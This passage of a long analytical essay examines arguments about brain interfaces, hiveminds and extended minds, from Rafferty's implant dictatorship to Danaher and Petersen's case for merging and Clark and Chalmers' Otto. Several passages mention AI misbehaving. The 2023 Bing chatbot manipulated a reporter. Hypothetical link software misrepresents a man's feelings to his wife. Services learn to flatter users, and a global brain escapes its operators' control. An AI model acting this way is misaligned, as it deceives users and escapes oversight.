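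In *No we should not develop telepathy*, Decker thinks a telepathy device that worked would be "the greatest aid of totalitarianism ever invented", but doubts that it will work well, because both people's thoughts and the brain recordings are noisy. More data might help, and according to Decker, a company called Conduit is collecting it by having people come to an office in San Francisco and talk with an AI while a non-invasive device records their brain activity.

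Working out what would change a belief is the step that most needs AI. The closest existing example is the adaptive implant for Parkinson's disease. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* explains that the software typically learns by trial and error, separately for each patient, how much current to apply as a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second gets stronger. This works because the software has to reduce only one measurement. Physicians have done something similar for a woman with severe depression whom no other treatment had helped. They recorded the pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and set an implant to interrupt it each time it appeared.

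Nobody has found a comparable way to measure a belief. The software could judge its success by what people said and did, but people who live under a dictatorship are used to pretending. It is probably easier for AI to find words that will change someone's mind, and that needs no implant.

As evidence that delivery is possible, Rafferty cites two mouse experiments in which stimulation reinforced a behavior or produced aversion. Particular neurons had been genetically altered to respond to light, and the mice came to favor or avoid the place where the light had come on. Rafferty also relies on the physiologist José Delgado, but Delgado's most famous demonstration gives reason not to read too much into such results. In 1963 he stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to an electrode in its brain. He thought he had suppressed the bull's aggression, but critics argued that he had merely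 forced it to turn aside.

Stimulation can produce movements, pain and emotions in humans. Rafferty writes that refined interfaces can already attach an emotion to a particular concept, citing a review of the future of neurotechnology. However, no experiment has used stimulation to make someone feel affection for a government.

There is direct evidence that people can mistake an outside influence for their own will. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported stimulating the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients felt an urge to move a limb or speak, and with a stronger current they believed they had done so, although their muscles had stayed still. Lyreskog and colleagues write that people often feel alienated from a brain interface at first but stop noticing it once they adjust. A well-integrated device might therefore arouse little suspicion.

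Unlike an urge to move a hand, a belief has to fit with the rest of a person's mind. A man who woke up in favor of a tax he had fought for ten years would remember fighting it, and would probably wonder what had changed his mind. Whoever controlled the link would do better to change his view gradually over many months, or to alter his mood and leave him to find his own reasons.

A dictator could control people without some of these steps. Hurting people whenever they thought about rebellion would require reading and delivery, but nobody would have to mistake the pain for their own opinion. Making everybody passive would require only delivery.

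### How a dictatorship might become permanent

Rafferty's argument covers these cruder methods as well as induced beliefs. Rafferty treats brain interfaces as a risk factor for an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify even if it killed nobody.

Dictatorships fall when foreigners conquer them or when their own people turn on them. Nuclear weapons already protect some of them from conquest. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008, as George Orwell had in 1945, that a totalitarian state could escape rebellion if it ruled the whole world, because its subjects would have no freer country to envy. Rafferty thinks brain interfaces would let a state escape rebellion without ruling the world.

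Surveillance would help a dictator find secret opponents, including party members who hide their doubts. But the regime would still have to arrest them, and arrests can provoke more unrest. Brain stimulation could remove the wish to resist. The state could make disloyal thoughts painful, or suppress anger at the government so that opposition never formed. It could put an implant in a captured rebel, who would then willingly lead the police to the others. A government with these powers would, in Rafferty's words, "need only turn up the dial" rather than appease anyone.

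If such regimes never fell, dictatorship could spread without any conquest. Democracies would still collapse now and then, as they do today, but none of them would ever recover. A simple model shows the logic. Let *p* be the chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship in a given year, and *q* the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy. If both stay constant, the share of countries under dictatorship eventually settles at

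p / (p + q)

Suppose that democracies last 300 years on average. If dictatorships last 50 years, about 14% of countries will be dictatorships in the long run. If they last 1,000 years, the share rises to 77%, and if they last forever, to 100%, however long the average democracy lasts. The process would be slow, though, with about 72% of the original democracies surviving after a century. Rafferty accepts that the timing is hard to predict, but argues for acting early because each country that falls makes the problem harder to solve.

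Rafferty (2020) made an earlier version of the argument in *A new x-risk factor*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. The post estimates the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five guesses: a 70% chance that advanced interfaces become widely available, 30% that some government uses them to control its population, 5% that this kind of rule spreads worldwide, 90% that it reaches nearly everyone, and 90% that it then lasts indefinitely. The product is about 0.85%, several times the 0.1% that the philosopher Toby Ord gives for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Less cautious guesses raise it to 5.4%.

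These numbers deserve little weight. Rafferty got the 70% partly by assuming that advanced interfaces would be easier to build than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in every area, and citing a survey that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2100. A commenter on the forum, who had looked at the subject for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, doubted the assumption because experimenting on living brains is so hard. AI has indeed advanced much faster than brain interfaces since then. The 2021 paper leaves the calculation out.

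### Adoption, precision and control

The argument works only if a great many people have implants. Another commenter pointed out that these would have to be cheap consumer devices that both read and write in detail, which probably means surgery, and that regulators could restrict surgery to medical uses. In a 2011 survey that Rafferty cites, 86% of researchers expected interfaces for healthy users to be on the market within ten years, and 64% expected brain-controlled prostheses by then. Simple headsets did appear, but Neuralink's implant is still in trials. Rafferty answers that adoption will come gradually and for good reasons, since each device will treat a disease or help someone move, and that a government could later take over the devices people already have.

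A dictator might not need to implant everyone. One commenter on the forum noted that uprisings rarely succeed unless part of the elite defects, and that Romania's 1989 revolution, which Rafferty counts as a popular uprising, was more of a coup by the security services. If that is right, implanting a few thousand officers and officials might protect a regime almost as well as implanting the whole population. That would strengthen Rafferty's argument in one respect, because it would no longer depend on a mass market. But officers and officials would have strong reasons to refuse the implants, and they are also the people best placed to do so.

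The required precision is a more serious obstacle. The signals that carry sight into the brain follow a broadly similar layout in everyone, but the commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute expected each person to represent complex thoughts in their own way. A system that recognized disloyalty in one brain might therefore fail in another. For simpler signals, however, *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that decoding software can apply some of what it learns from one subject to another, and predicts that training on many people's recordings will cut device setup time from hours to minutes. Nobody has shown that this would work for political opinions.

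People might also learn to evade the device. Someone who felt pain whenever they thought about rebellion might stop thinking about it, or might learn to think about it in a way the software did not recognize. The software could then adapt, and it is unclear whether people could keep evading it. Under existing dictatorships, people invent jokes and code words to get past the censor, but they can test those on one another, which would be harder with a private thought.

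Rafferty assumes only that each country has a secure ruler, not that one ruler controls the world, but even that is a lot to assume. If the ruling group stays free of implants, its members can still plot against one another, and whoever wins a coup takes over the controls. If the ruler has an implant too, someone else must operate it. Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. One commenter suggested that only a carefully built AI could keep a regime's goals fixed for thousands of years, in which case the danger comes mainly from the AI.

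The commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute also challenged the claim that democracies must keep falling, arguing that a free country could use the same technology to protect itself. For instance, its soldiers could swear to uphold the constitution while an interface checked that they meant it. In the model above, that would lower *p*. Heads of state could also prove to one another that they had no secret weapons programs, which would make treaties much easier to enforce. These proposals depend on very accurate mind reading, so anyone who finds them plausible should also take the surveillance half of Rafferty's argument seriously. The proposals would also require free countries to monitor the thoughts of their own soldiers and leaders.

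Rafferty considers several defenses but has little confidence in any of them. Countries could ban non-medical implants by treaty, as many have banned land mines, but interfaces need no rare material that inspectors could track, and governments often drop inconvenient protections in a crisis. An electromagnetic pulse could disable the implants and free the people wearing them, but it would also disable devices that patients need to speak or move.

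Stimulation would be worse than surveillance because it could remove opposition that surveillance can only detect. But the argument doesn't show that a regime using it would last forever. Even a small chance of collapse each year adds up over centuries, so every country would end up a dictatorship only if that chance were practically zero.

### Desires that nobody can trace

Rafferty's dictator would at least know which desires the state had planted. In a network linking many people, perhaps nobody would know where a desire had started. Lyreskog and colleagues call this problem "opaque ownership".

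Suppose eight fund managers link their brains through an AI Organizer, and they all feel an urge to sell. One manager may have panicked, the Organizer may have combined several mild doubts into a strong one, or the company that runs it may have adjusted the software. The urge could feel the same to each manager in all three cases. Lyreskog and colleagues think that in a network of thousands, perhaps no member would feel they had made a decision or even tried to, although the network had plainly made one.

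This matters for autonomy because people often reconsider a desire when they learn where it came from. Someone who realizes that an advertisement gave them a craving can decide to ignore it. It also matters for blame. One could try to blame the member whose brain controlled the action, but Lyreskog and colleagues object that several members might each control a small part of it without understanding the goal, and that others might contribute without knowing anything was happening. They tentatively suggest that members could be responsible for what they intended or could have foreseen. If the managers neither intended nor foresaw the sale, this rule would excuse all of them, to the benefit of anyone who had secretly caused it.

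Most people can't easily trace where their ordinary desires come from, such as a wish to live by the sea. A digital link might make the origin of a desire easier to find, because the signals pass through a computer that can record them. An auditor could check whose signal came first and what the Organizer did with it. But the record would not show how each brain interpreted the signal, and if the Organizer had learned its own way of weighing the members' contributions, its engineers might be unable to explain the result. The company would also probably hold the record, so auditors could not fully rely on it if they suspected the company of manipulation.

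### A network with nobody in charge

The desire to sell might also have come from a process that no person or company planned. The global brain that Schneider predicts would work this way. Her argument has four premises: AI becomes hyperintelligent, at least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, people become nodes in it, and those people are then part of the global brain. To count as a global brain, a system must behave like an economy, with parts that adapt to one another and produce results nobody planned.

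AI is already hyperintelligent in Schneider's sense, since a chatbot that writes ten pages in seconds qualifies even if it invents some of the facts. The comparison with stock traders showed that it is just as easy to qualify as a node. The last premise adds little to the definition of a node, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that a global brain exists or soon will.

Schneider supports this case mainly with what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem. A megasystem is a set of AI services that work together closely enough to behave as one system. Companies can correct their own products, as Microsoft did in 2023 after its Bing chatbot said it wanted to hack computers and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. But no company or government has authority over a system that forms out of rival companies' services. Schneider compares testing one chatbot at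 a time to studying a single bird to explain a flock. Even experts might not be able to tell where a megasystem begins and ends, because one app can belong to several at once.

Schneider offers little evidence that services would organize themselves in this way. She cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's AI players learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over the other team. The players found tactics nobody had taught them, but OpenAI had set up the contest and rewarded them for winning. The two teams also remained opponents, so the game is poor evidence that competing systems will merge. Schneider also observes that Google makes it inconvenient to combine its services with a competitor's, which suggests commercial rivalry may keep megasystems apart.

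The claim that a global brain already exists is hard to confirm or refute. Schneider suggests that governments may run "shadow megasystems" that secretly draw on the data of public ones. That is plausible, since intelligence agencies have reasons to want the data. But a system that a government built and directs would not be an example of services organizing themselves.

All four premises could be true without anything controlling what people believe. Schneider argues for that control separately, using social media. Platforms show people upsetting material because it keeps them watching, and she argues that a rapid stream of it favors quick emotional learning over deliberation. Chatbots that know a user's weaknesses could do this more effectively. But on her account, such material mostly strengthens beliefs people already hold. That could harm their judgment by making them more stubborn and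 more hostile to one another, but it is very different from giving everyone the same new belief.

A more modest version of her argument seems stronger. Rival services could push people in the same direction without merging or even communicating. If each company's software learned to flatter users because flattery kept them coming back, users would get much the same treatment everywhere. Regulators could still investigate this one company at a time, even though nobody had planned it.

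Schneider's argument also poses a problem for Rafferty's dictator. She distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organization controls, from an autonomous one that pursues its own goals, and she thinks the first could become the second. A ruler who wanted to monitor and adjust millions of minds would need AI to do most of the work. If such systems are as hard to understand as Schneider argues, the ruler might be unable to tell whether the AI was still producing loyalty to the state.

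## The case for merging minds

Rafferty's dictator would use brain links on people who had no say. Danaher and Petersen ask whether a merger would still be so bad if everyone in it had chosen to join. They start from the Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek* who capture other species and absorb them into a collective, but in their version the collective comes to Earth and lets each person decide whether to merge. They argue that merging could be a good choice.

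They conclude only that a hivemind society is one desirable future among several, not necessarily the best, and that nobody should impose it on people who don't want it. They use "society" to include groups as small as two people. In a 2020 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, titled *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)*, Danaher called the argument "a bit out of leftfield" and invited other philosophers to criticize or even ridicule it.

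Danaher and Petersen use the visitors from space to raise a more practical question. They think people are already drifting toward closer connection through their phones and shared software, and they ask whether to welcome or resist this. They mostly defend the extreme case, in which individuals dissolve into the collective. But several of their arguments work much better for a group agent whose members remain separate people, and good reasons to work more closely with colleagues don't by themselves justify merging with them.

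### The argument from openness

Danaher and Petersen begin with an argument that they describe as a warm-up. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If moral norms vary greatly between periods and cultures, people should accept that their own norms may be wrong and be willing to consider others.
2. Moral norms do vary greatly between periods and cultures.
3. So people should accept that their own norms may be wrong and be willing to consider others.
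4. Western individualism, which treats the individual as what matters most morally, is one such norm.
5. So people who hold it should be willing to consider alternatives, including a hivemind society.

They support the second premise with the example of a white man in Europe in the late 1700s, who would probably have approved of slavery and legal torture and opposed equal rights for women. They support the fourth with histories by J. B. Schneewind and Larry Siedentop, according to which individualism developed over centuries. The early Greeks, for example, put the family and the state first.

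An argument this general could justify considering almost anything, including a return to slavery. Danaher and Petersen accept that people need standards for judging the alternatives, and propose using values most people already hold, such as intimacy and impartiality. A critic might reply that a hivemind would be too alien for those values to apply. Danaher and Petersen answer that people could get there by small steps and approve of each one. A button on the skull might let someone silently tell their spouse they want to leave a party. A later version might let a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and a still later one might let people share emotions.

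Each of those steps sounds pleasant, but the first nine will have changed the people who approve of the tenth. If Sirois is right that connection weakens the desire to be an individual, they would approve partly because the desire that would have made them object had weakened. Their approval would therefore be weaker evidence than the approval of people deciding about the first step.

### Four reasons to want a hivemind

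Danaher and Petersen think a hivemind would be desirable if it brought important goods and made up for what people lost. It need not preserve everything people value, because no way of life does. A devoted parent, for instance, may have to give up some success at work.

Danaher and Petersen first discuss the good of intimacy. Friends and lovers want to know each other, and having separate minds limits how well they can. They quote Ernest Becker, who wrote that people keep bumping into each other's exteriors and falling away, even during sex. Sharing experiences directly would remove that barrier. But intimacy seems to need two people, and a complete merger would leave only one. Danaher and Petersen reply that a partial merger would bring people much closer while keeping them separate. They also doubt that separateness is essential to intimacy, since people who seek intimacy are trying to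 dissolve the boundaries between them, and that aim gives them no reason to stop before the boundaries are gone.

The reply about partial mergers is good. The other is less convincing, because people may not mention a desire's limit when nobody can reach it. People who long to be understood usually want another person to understand them.

Danaher and Petersen also argue that merged minds would solve problems better. They claim that an untrained human alone in the wild would die sooner than a chimpanzee, because humans survive on tools and techniques that other people worked out. A lone genius could once transform a science, but many discoveries now take large international teams, and some papers involve what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "distributed comprehension", in which no single author understands the whole. Danaher and Petersen infer that people will need more rational unity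 just to maintain their present wealth.

Danaher and Petersen argue that finding a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it, in answer to the objection that an achievement is valuable only if individuals achieve it. They admit to a nagging suspicion that the value of achievement may depend on individuals, but for something like a cure, their answer seems right. The bigger difficulty is that large research teams already succeed without merging. Their members share data and drafts, and they argue, which is one way they find mistakes. Anyone who wants to go further would have to show that the separateness of scientists' minds holds research back, rather than, say, the cost of experiments.

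### Parfit, the Buddhists and impartiality

The argument from impartiality is more ambitious, because Danaher and Petersen use it to present individualism as a moral handicap. They say people favor themselves partly because they believe they are separate, lasting selves, and draw on Parfit to argue that this belief is largely an illusion.

Parfit denied that there is any soul or special fact about the brain that makes someone the same person over time. In his view, there is only the chain of psychological links described earlier, and imaginary cases can break it or split it in two. Danaher illustrates this in *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) by comparing borders with rivers. A border between two countries is real and can matter a great deal, but it exists only because people treat it as a border, whereas a river would be there anyway. For Parfit,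 the boundary between one person and another is more like a border. People therefore have less reason than they think to favor whoever will have their body in 20 years over a stranger who lives 20 yards away. Parfit found this liberating, and wrote that he had felt trapped in a glass tunnel before he changed his view but now lived "in the open air."

Many Buddhists reached a similar view much earlier. Monima Chadha, a philosopher whom Danaher and Petersen cite, interprets the Abhidharma tradition as rejecting both a self that lasts through time and a self that owns its actions. Members of that tradition blame attachment to the self for greed, pride and jealousy, and for much of people's anxiety. Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind would end this attachment completely, because its members would no longer be distinct agents and so could not favor one agent over another. But they acknowledge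 that individualism also encourages virtues like courage and a sense of responsibility, and that someone who believes in the self can live a good life. They claim only that there are other good ways to live.

The step from Parfit's view of identity to impartial morality is controversial, and Steuwer (2020) argues in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that Parfit was mistaken to take it. Even if Parfit was right, it is unclear what merging would contribute. Parfit changed his outlook by thinking, and Buddhists change theirs partly by meditating, without a device. Lyreskog and colleagues also don't see how a collective mind would make anyone more impartial, and they note that it could be partial too. A merged family of four might favor itself over the neighbors, as families do now. If everyone on Earth joined, there would be no outsiders to neglect, but looking after everyone would then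 be a form of self-interest.

### Meaning without a self

Danaher and Petersen borrow Baptiste Le Bihan's argument that life can have meaning even if there is no self. Some philosophers think a meaningful life consists of satisfaction or pleasure, others that it consists of doing something objectively worthwhile, like discovering a truth or creating something beautiful, and others that it takes both. None of these theories requires a single, separate person to do the enjoying or discovering. Some religious views do, because they make meaning depend on an eternal soul.

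Danaher and Petersen add that a hivemind might make life more meaningful. Robert Nozick held that people find meaning by going beyond their own limits, particularly by becoming part of something larger. A merged person would do that literally. They might also escape death, since a collective could continue indefinitely, as a company can outlive its founders.

This shows fairly well that a collective could have a meaningful existence, but not that joining it would make its members' lives more meaningful. Le Bihan's answer consoles someone who already believes they have no self, but someone who believes they have one may care whether they will still exist to enjoy the meaning. The promise of a longer life has the same problem, because someone who merged completely might gain no extra years, just as a founder gains none when their company outlives them. The promise makes more sense for a partial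 merger that somehow kept each member alive.

### Whether people can stop being individuals

All of this assumes that people could stop living as individuals if they wanted to. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave a reason to doubt this in her 1989 paper *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She grants Parfit that no deep fact makes someone one person, but argues that people have to be unified anyway, for practical reasons.

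One reason is that each person has only one body to act with. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to the limbs, neither would succeed. Something close to this happened to a man with a split brain, whose one hand tried to hug his wife as the other shoved her away. The other reason comes from what it is like to make a choice. Someone deciding whether to quit their job looks for reasons and thinks of themselves as the one who chooses between fear and boredom, rather than just waiting to see which is stronger.

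Korsgaard extends this over time. Most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, takes years, so they have to treat their future selves as continuing what they are doing now. In her words, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She compares a person to a state. People who share a territory form a state because they need a way to settle disputes and make decisions, and they do so without creating any mysterious extra entity. Desires and habits share a body, so the need for them to form a person is even more urgent.

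Tim Christie made a related argument in 2009 that starts from biology. Each human is a separate organism with a history to draw on, and most can plan for their own future. Christie thinks a morality for humans has to fit these facts, even if they are shallow in Parfit's sense. To show how much morality depends on these facts, he imagined two other species, which Danaher describes in Philosophical Disquisitions.

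The "mergers" are exactly like humans except that whenever two unattached ones meet, they shake hands by reflex and their hands fuse for several years. Both feel a cut to the shared hand, but each keeps their own desires and can block the other's plans. Danaher points out that a merger could not reliably promise anything without their partner's cooperation, and that nobody could imprison one of them without imprisoning both. Members of the "collective" have separate bodies but one mind. They share every memory and pain, and if one wins the lottery, they are all elated. Each body would presumably matter about as much as a single cell does in a human. Christie found the morality of such a species hard to imagine, and took this as evidence that separateness matters a great deal to human morality.

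Danaher doubts this inference. Parfit could say that what really matters morally is the same for every species, so anything that would stop mattering among the collective was never fundamental. That seems a fair reply, but Christie could still say that a morality for humans should rely on facts about humans, even if those facts aren't fundamental.

Danaher and Petersen give four replies to Korsgaard and Christie. One is that humans are already more like bees than Christie allows, because people build cultures whose overall direction nobody in them can see. This reply seems weak, because a clerk can decide whether to quit without understanding the whole economy.

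They also point to people who don't experience themselves as lasting individuals. The philosopher Galen Strawson says he feels like a series of short-lived selves that share a body, and many Buddhists reject the self altogether. But Strawson's account concerns the connection between his past and his future, not between him and other people. Someone can feel no connection to the man he was last year and still tell his own toothache from his neighbor's. Korsgaard's argument also doesn't depend on how anyone feels, since even Strawson has only one body to act with.

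The reply about technology is much better. Korsgaard and Christie both tie their arguments to the way human bodies now work, and a good enough link might change that. Korsgaard calls the human body the basic kind of agent only "as things stand". She accepts that there are "agents of different sizes", and that two people who communicate can become a single agent for a particular activity. She adds that mere technological possibilities don't affect her main point, that the need to act and live unifies an agent. So she hasn't ruled out a hivemind, but she has given a reason to think that a link alone wouldn't produce one. Two linked people would still have two bodies, and one could cook while the other went for a run. They would have much less need to settle on a single plan than two halves of a brain do, unless they had a project they could carry out only as one agent.

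Finally, Danaher and Petersen suggest that a hivemind might simply be a larger individual, and so could keep much of what people value about individualism. They admit that this sounds paradoxical after they have criticized individualism so much. The suggestion also undercuts their argument from impartiality. If Korsgaard is right, a larger agent would need its own point of view and have its own life to lead, so it would have interests of its own to be selfish about. It would still have the attachment to self that Buddhists warn against, even though its members had lost their separate selves.

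### Communism and nationalism

Critics can also point out that millions of people died when governments tried to put the group above the individual. Danaher and Petersen reply that communists were not trying to create a group mind. They wanted to end capitalism and make people freer and more equal, which are in many ways individualist aims. Nationalist regimes wanted an ethnically pure state that they could glorify and defend. Both were willing to sacrifice people for a future utopia, and someone who regards the hivemind as only one good option among many cannot justify sacrificing people that way.

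People suffered under communism because officials claimed to speak for the group and could overrule anyone who disagreed, so the comparison doesn't really depend on what the communists were aiming for. In a partial merger, where members still have interests of their own, somebody or something might also end up deciding what the group wanted. Danaher and Petersen's condition that nobody be forced to join addresses this risk more directly than anything they say about the communists' goals, but it raises the question of whether anyone can validly consent to such a change.

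They add that earlier attempts may have failed because people could not help remaining individuals, and that better technology could remove that obstacle. This is hardly reassuring, because people who kept their own opinions could at least see that the regime was failing and sometimes resist it. Rafferty worries that a government might acquire technology that would stop people from keeping their own opinions.

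### Nyholm's objections

Besides the risks to members of a merged mind described earlier, Nyholm raised other objections in his 2021 debate with Danaher. One is that shared experience may not make sense. If two people merged while one body was hot and the other cold, it is hard to say what the merged mind would feel. It couldn't feel simply hot or simply cold, and feeling lukewarm would match neither body.

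Danaher and Petersen answer that sharing comes in degrees and that the brain's sense of its own body is surprisingly flexible. Besides the rubber hand illusion, they cite experiments in which people felt that they had left their bodies, or that what was happening to a virtual body was happening to them. They also cite the philosopher Paul Churchland, who suggested that linked people might understand each other as the two halves of one brain do, closely and efficiently but without words.

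Danaher had raised a version of the problem himself in 2018, when he wrote in Philosophical Disquisitions that the members of fictional collectives like the Borg always seem to keep some individuality. Without it there would be only one thinker, and so nobody to share a thought with.

Danaher seems to have the better argument about whether a shared mind is coherent. A person with a hand in hot water and a foot in cold water can feel both at once, so a mind with two bodies could presumably feel heat in one and cold in the other. As Danaher noticed, "shared" would be the wrong word for the experience of a completely merged mind, but a mind with two bodies would not be a contradiction. Nyholm's example still raises a practical problem. Zohny and Savulescu note that the Hogan twins at least share their surroundings, and that a merged mind with bodies in different places might be unable to get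 around. A mind that saw a kitchen and a motorway at the same time would have to keep track of which view belonged to which body, and nobody knows whether a human brain could learn to do that.

Nyholm also objected that past changes in values don't show that further change would be good. Nyholm is right, and the argument from openness is not by itself a reason to merge. Danaher and Petersen can reply that they use it only to support a willingness to consider hiveminds, and that they argue separately that hiveminds would be good. But their examples of past moral change may even count against them. Abolishing slavery, giving women equal rights and ending legal torture all gave individuals more protection from other people and from the state, so if that history shows a direction, it is toward individualism.

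The remaining objection, from Nyholm, draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and holds that values should fit together and support one another, so people should not simply trade one for another. Danaher and Petersen assume the opposite when they say that a hivemind could be worth the loss of individuality, as having a child can be worth a slower career.

This is unresolved because it depends on an older dispute about whether important values ever really conflict. That dispute matters most for intimacy. If intimacy just means sharing as much as possible, people could reasonably give up some separateness to get more of it. But if part of intimacy is caring about someone as a separate person, a full merger would destroy both, and there would be no trade to make. Danaher can fairly say that most actual choices involve giving something up, but this shows only that people lack the time and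 money to pursue everything they value, not that the values themselves conflict.

### With an AI system in between

Danaher and Petersen write about joining human minds to one another. In their examples, the technology accurately relays one person's experience to another, so that a grandmother sees what a parent sees. Zohny and Savulescu leave AI out of their discussion to keep it grounded. But if different brains represent complex thoughts differently, a link between them would need translation software, and its translations would sometimes be guesses. Lyreskog and colleagues' "co-thinker" might also add thoughts of its own.

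This change most weakens the argument from intimacy. Suppose a man feels vaguely uneasy about his marriage, and the system has learned that his wife gets upset when he is vague, so it presents his unease to her as concern about her health. She feels closer to him but knows less about him. A system that only translated, and did so accurately, would do less harm, since two people can fall in love through an interpreter. But the couple would need some way to check its accuracy, and the most obvious way is to talk, which is the limited kind of contact they hoped to get beyond.

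The argument from problem-solving holds up best, since a cure is just as useful if an AI system helped to find it. However, the argument becomes a weaker reason to merge, because if software can combine what a thousand researchers know, the researchers can send it their results and keep the rest of their thoughts private. Danaher and Petersen also want the group to achieve its own goals, but a system that decided what each member learned could influence which goals they had.

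Whether such a group was impartial would depend largely on the system. An Organizer could count every member's pain equally, which people find very hard to do. But the members would be no less selfish than before. They would have handed some of their decisions to software, and its designers would decide how much each member's pain counted and whether an outsider's counted at all.

The effect on the argument from meaning is less clear. Le Bihan's answer doesn't require a worthwhile activity to be the work of a single self, so it could presumably allow an AI system to be part of the group that does it. But if the system did most of the discovering, people might get little meaning from belonging to the group. A junior member of a large laboratory may already feel much the same, so the difference would be one of degree.

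An AI system in the link would also complicate the idea that a hivemind could be a larger individual. Korsgaard thinks people can change drastically and remain themselves, provided they bring the changes about. A coward who became brave through surgery would still be the author of the change if they had chosen the operation because they wanted to be brave. By that standard, a couple who decided to merge might survive even a very deep merger. But if the system introduced beliefs and desires that neither of them had asked for, those changes would come from outside. Korsgaard allows that people can make a desire their own by reflecting on it and endorsing it, even if it simply arose in them. The couple could do that only if they could reflect without the system influencing their conclusions.

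## The case that AI integration extends agency

A grandmother who watched a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes would share the experience and still be herself. Similarly, many people who want closer ties with AI hope to remember more, work faster or speak again after a stroke, while still deciding for themselves what to say. One influential philosophical view holds that this kind of integration is nothing new, because people's minds already include some of the things they use.

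### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, the game that BrainNet's designers later simplified. A player can check whether a block will fit by rotating it in their head, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant rotates the block as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job from outside the skull, and Clark and Chalmers argue that excluding it for that reason assumes what needs to be proved. In their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens elsewhere.

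Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with the example of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. On their view, a twin of Otto with an identical brain who had mistakenly written "51st Street" would hold a different belief.

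Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They reply that this adds a needless step to the explanation, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. Otto could lose the notebook, but Inga's memory is also fallible, since she could get drunk and forget the address.

Not every reference book is part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

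1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial but are unsure about the fourth, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. They thought the Internet would probably fail the test, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Such people were rare in 1998 but are common now.

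Supporters of embedded cognition, a rival view, say Otto's notebook only helps a mind that stays inside the head. Otto gets to the museum either way, so the case that tools enlarge people's powers doesn't depend on which view is right. The dispute matters more for how others should treat him. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

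Whether an AI system counts as part of its user's mind also affects who is to blame when it goes wrong. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine a recruiter named Janet who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate against some candidates. The developer seems mainly responsible if the system is only a tool, but the biased decisions are Janet's if it is part of her mind. People who want credit for what they achieve with AI would presumably also have to accept blame for what it gets wrong.

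### A notebook with aims of its own

Otto wrote his own entries, and they stay as he left them. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, and its developer has trained it to favor some answers over others. Barandiaran and Almendros argue in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that working with a language model comes closer to producing a person's intentions than using any earlier technology did. They call the result "midtended" agency. For example, a man might start an email to complain to his landlord, accept the software's suggested ending, and end up apologizing instead.

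Clark is fairly optimistic about such tools. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 essay in Nature Communications, he treats them as the latest in a long line of technologies that people have thought with, and cites research on the board game Go. After a program beat the world's best players, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had tried before. Their own skill improved without any connection between their brains and a machine.

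Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, quotes Clark's advice on using generative AI: "Treat it like a colleague that sometimes has great ideas". Clark warns that at other times it goes badly wrong, and he recommends thinking about a subject before asking AI about it.

It is sensible to treat a language model like an erratic colleague, but Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook, and that is one of the conditions for the notebook to be part of his mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended", because a careful user checks its answers. Someone who stops checking comes closer to making the model part of their mind, but also lets whoever controls the model change what they believe.

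Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe a notebook entry that someone had tampered with. Clowes and colleagues think he would. In their version, an intruder changes Otto's belief by changing the address to 43rd Street while he sleeps. Rafferty's dictator would need to decode a brain and stimulate it precisely to do the same, whereas the intruder needs only a pen because Otto trusts his notebook.

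Frankel describes a 2019 experiment that shows a small version of this. Researchers at the University of Waterloo gave volunteers a list of words to memorize and let them type it out as an aid. They then secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the original. But the volunteers had little reason to suspect a trick, and an extra word is much easier to accept than a new political opinion.

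Trust also seems to weaken the memories that would help people notice tampering. *Let it go* reviews experiments in which people wrote down words as they studied them. Those who expected to have their notes during the test, but didn't get them, remembered less than those who knew from the start that they wouldn't have them. People apparently memorize more when they doubt that their notes will be available. Someone with a very reliable assistant has less reason to memorize things, and may have nothing to compare its answers with.

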